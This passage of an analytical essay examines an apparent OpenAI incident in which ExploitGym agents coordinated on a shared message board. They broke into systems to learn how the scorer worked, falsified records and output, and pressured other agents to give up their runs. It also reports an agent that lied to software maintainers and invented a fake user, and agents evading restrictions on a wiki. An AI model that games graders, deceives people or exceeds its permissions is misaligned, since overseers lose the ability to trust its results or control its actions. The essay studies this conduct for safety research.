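Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and written. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, and cared less about finding solutions. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other were communicating on a message board of their own, and about 700 of them joined the break-in.

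Each agent's task was to find a hidden piece of data by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, because the weakness couldn't be exploited. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer and fail them for cheating. They spent the next few days looking for a way around this check.

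The agents expected a check that OpenAI had never included, so the answers they already had would have passed. Their mistake makes the incident more informative than most, because they had the right answers but didn't expect a good grade for them, and agents with different goals would have behaved differently in that situation.

| Goal | Expected behaviour on an impossible task |
|---|---|
| Do the task as its designers intended | Report that it is impossible |
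| Find the right answer by any means | Stop once it has the answer |
| Pass its own task | Make the answer look legitimate without putting its own run at risk |
| Help the whole group pass | Make answers look legitimate, and give up its own run if that helps enough others |

Agents that only wanted the right answer could have stopped on the first night, but the ones on the board continued because they thought the scorer would reject it. Their behaviour therefore depended on what they believed the scorer would accept, which is close to how Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking. To test this, an experimenter would also have told a second group of agents that there was no such check and observed whether they stopped.

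The last two goals in the table are harder to tell apart. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the group information about the scorer. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. One of these recruiters argued that the agent it was addressing had no score to lose, because it had already seen an answer it shouldn't have, and that the experiment could save hundreds of others.

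Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing if it carries on. If it runs an experiment that ends its own run, 300 other agents each become one percentage point more likely to pass. If the agent cares only about its own score, it refuses, because it would lose 0.02 expected passes and gain nothing. If it counts every agent's score equally, it agrees, because the others would gain three expected passes in total. An agent that is certain to fail loses nothing by agreeing, so it might agree even if it cared only about its own score.

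Many of the volunteers may have been in that last position, so their sacrifices are weaker evidence of concern for the group than they first appear. Still, an ideal reward learner such as AIXI would give no weight to other agents' scores. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

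Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists the reasons the agents wrote down for joining the group. The most common was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Other agents wanted the solution to a particular task, or access to equipment the group could share.

### Grade, task or persistence

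ExploitGym is a benchmark, and people normally use benchmark scores to measure models, not to train them. If that was true of these runs, the agents had no reward signal to seize and were pursuing a score that would not have affected them, at least through training. Turner argued that systems would not come to value the reward signal itself, and the agents' behavior does not prove him wrong.

The agents may instead have been trying to finish their tasks, but with an odd idea of what finishing meant. When a system trains on many scored tasks, the ones it finishes are nearly always marked as passed. "Finish the task" and "get the task marked as finished" would then be as hard to tell apart in training as the coin and the right-hand end of the level were in CoinRun. On an impossible task, only the second goal can be achieved, and these agents pursued it.

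Another possibility is that training had mainly taught the agents not to give up. OpenAI called the main model involved the "highly-persistent internal model". An agent that keeps trying after exhausting every honest approach has only dishonest ones left. Persistence better explains why the agents continued for days than why they concentrated on the scorer, since they still needed some idea of what would count as success.

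Whatever their motive, some of what the agents attempted was wireheading in the broad sense. At least 20 per cent of the agents whose transcripts the investigators had were clearly interested in altering the record of their own actions, which they expected the scorer to read. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained output that the agents had falsified, though every case the investigators saw was a small test. This resembles warming the greenhouse thermometer, because it gives the scorer false evidence without changing the scorer. The agents also looked for ways to tamper with the grading process, which is more like overwriting the register. They did not find a general way to get past the scorer during the week that Wijk and colleagues studied. OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its systems after that week, but the investigation did not cover those break-ins.

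The agents paid much less attention to people than the reward maximisers Hutter and Bostrom described. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that wrote about altering their transcripts always aimed to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But the agents believed a machine would grade them, so even one that cared only about its grade would have had little reason to manipulate or threaten anyone.

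In an earlier incident, agents cheated without showing the same interest in scoring. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes 18,000 posts left on an obscure German wiki in June 2026 by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. Their task was to look things up on the web, and OpenAI had not meant to let them post there. They asked each other for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. An agent that only wanted to complete its task would have had reason to do all of this.

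### Two readings of the record

On one reading, trained systems rarely pursue reward for its own sake. They cheat to get difficult or impossible tasks done. The newest models from two of the leading companies cheat at low rates, which suggests that developers can train much of the behaviour away. The agents on the message board gave up their own chances in order to help others, which we would not expect from the theory of reward learners. None of these systems seized its reward and then went idle, as AIXI did in its maze.

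On the other reading, training increasingly favours systems that aim for the grade itself. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, defended a version of this view at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports that he told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that training gives a system an incentive to score highly, not to help people, and that more complex systems are learning to game their grading. Hinton added that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

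Some of Turner's critics argue that training on many tasks strengthens a general routine for working out what scores well. The ExploitGym agents provide some support for this. They had many different tasks, but hundreds of them worked together on a way to fool the scorer, which would help with all of the tasks.

Christiano's own example is less clear. He described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude published malicious code to help it with a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it lied to them and invented another user to pressure them. Field presents this as gaming the grading, but the maintainers were not grading the agent. They were an obstacle to its task, and an agent that cared only about the task could have treated them the same way. The case is alarming, but it doesn't help us tell the two readings apart.

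The low rates in Gray Swan's tests don't help much either. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the same month, Christiano said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. He did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He could therefore accept that cheating is becoming rarer and still expect it to become a serious problem later.

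The two readings differ more about work that graders cannot check. Suppose the greenhouse owner visits every night with her own thermometer and corrects the controller's reward whenever the two thermometers disagree, so the controller learns to heat the air. If it has learned to care about warm air, or has just got into the habit of heating it, it will keep heating the air after she stops visiting. If it has learned to aim at its reward, it will go back to warming its own thermometer once it realises that she isn't coming. Its behaviour is the same in every case while she keeps visiting.

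Christiano's forecast doesn't depend entirely on this disagreement. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as defining a takeover as AI systems "pursuing goals" being in charge and people being unable to stop them. Those goals might have nothing to do with reward. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate for the coming year, which is a personal judgement, not a calculation from the rate at which models cheat. Someone could think reward-seeking is rare and still find his estimate reasonable, or think it is common and expect developers to deal with it.

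### Why the records leave the motive open

When an agent writes that it wants to learn how the scorer works, it states an immediate aim but rarely explains why it wants to pass. The same sentence could come from an agent that values the grade for its own sake, one that sees passing as part of the task, or one that fears its developers would retrain it if it failed.

The ExploitGym agents may at least have been candid in their reasoning. They worried that the scorer would read the record of their actions, but they made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even when it was about cheating. OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may therefore have learned not to worry about who would read it. This makes their reasoning better evidence than it would be if training had penalised them for admitting to cheating.

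There was far too much of it for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. This used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

They also studied only the 1,200 agents that had used the message board, at most about 6 per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched on the benchmark. Many of the 1,200 had turned to cheating because their tasks were impossible. The investigation shows how agents reasoned once they had started to cheat, but it cannot show how many would cheat on ordinary work.

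OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates and could remove any information that was not already public, although the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers, so they couldn't test how it would behave if told that the second check did not exist.

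Companies also decide which incidents the public hears about. Outside researchers discovered the posts on the German wiki, and OpenAI later acknowledged them and said it was working out when and how to disclose such cases. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. It wants companies to keep systematic records and to investigate the most serious cases, including the motives behind them and how training and working conditions produced those motives. Until they do, we can't tell whether the published cases are typical or only the ones too conspicuous to keep quiet.

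Few of these systems had an easy way to control their reward. Hundreds of ExploitGym agents worked on the scorer for days without finding a general way past it, so we don't know whether they would have submitted their answers and stopped or tried to keep control of the scorer. They had little reason to keep control, because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, leaving no later reward to protect. Bostrom's machine, by contrast, defends its reward because it expects to keep receiving it for a very long time.
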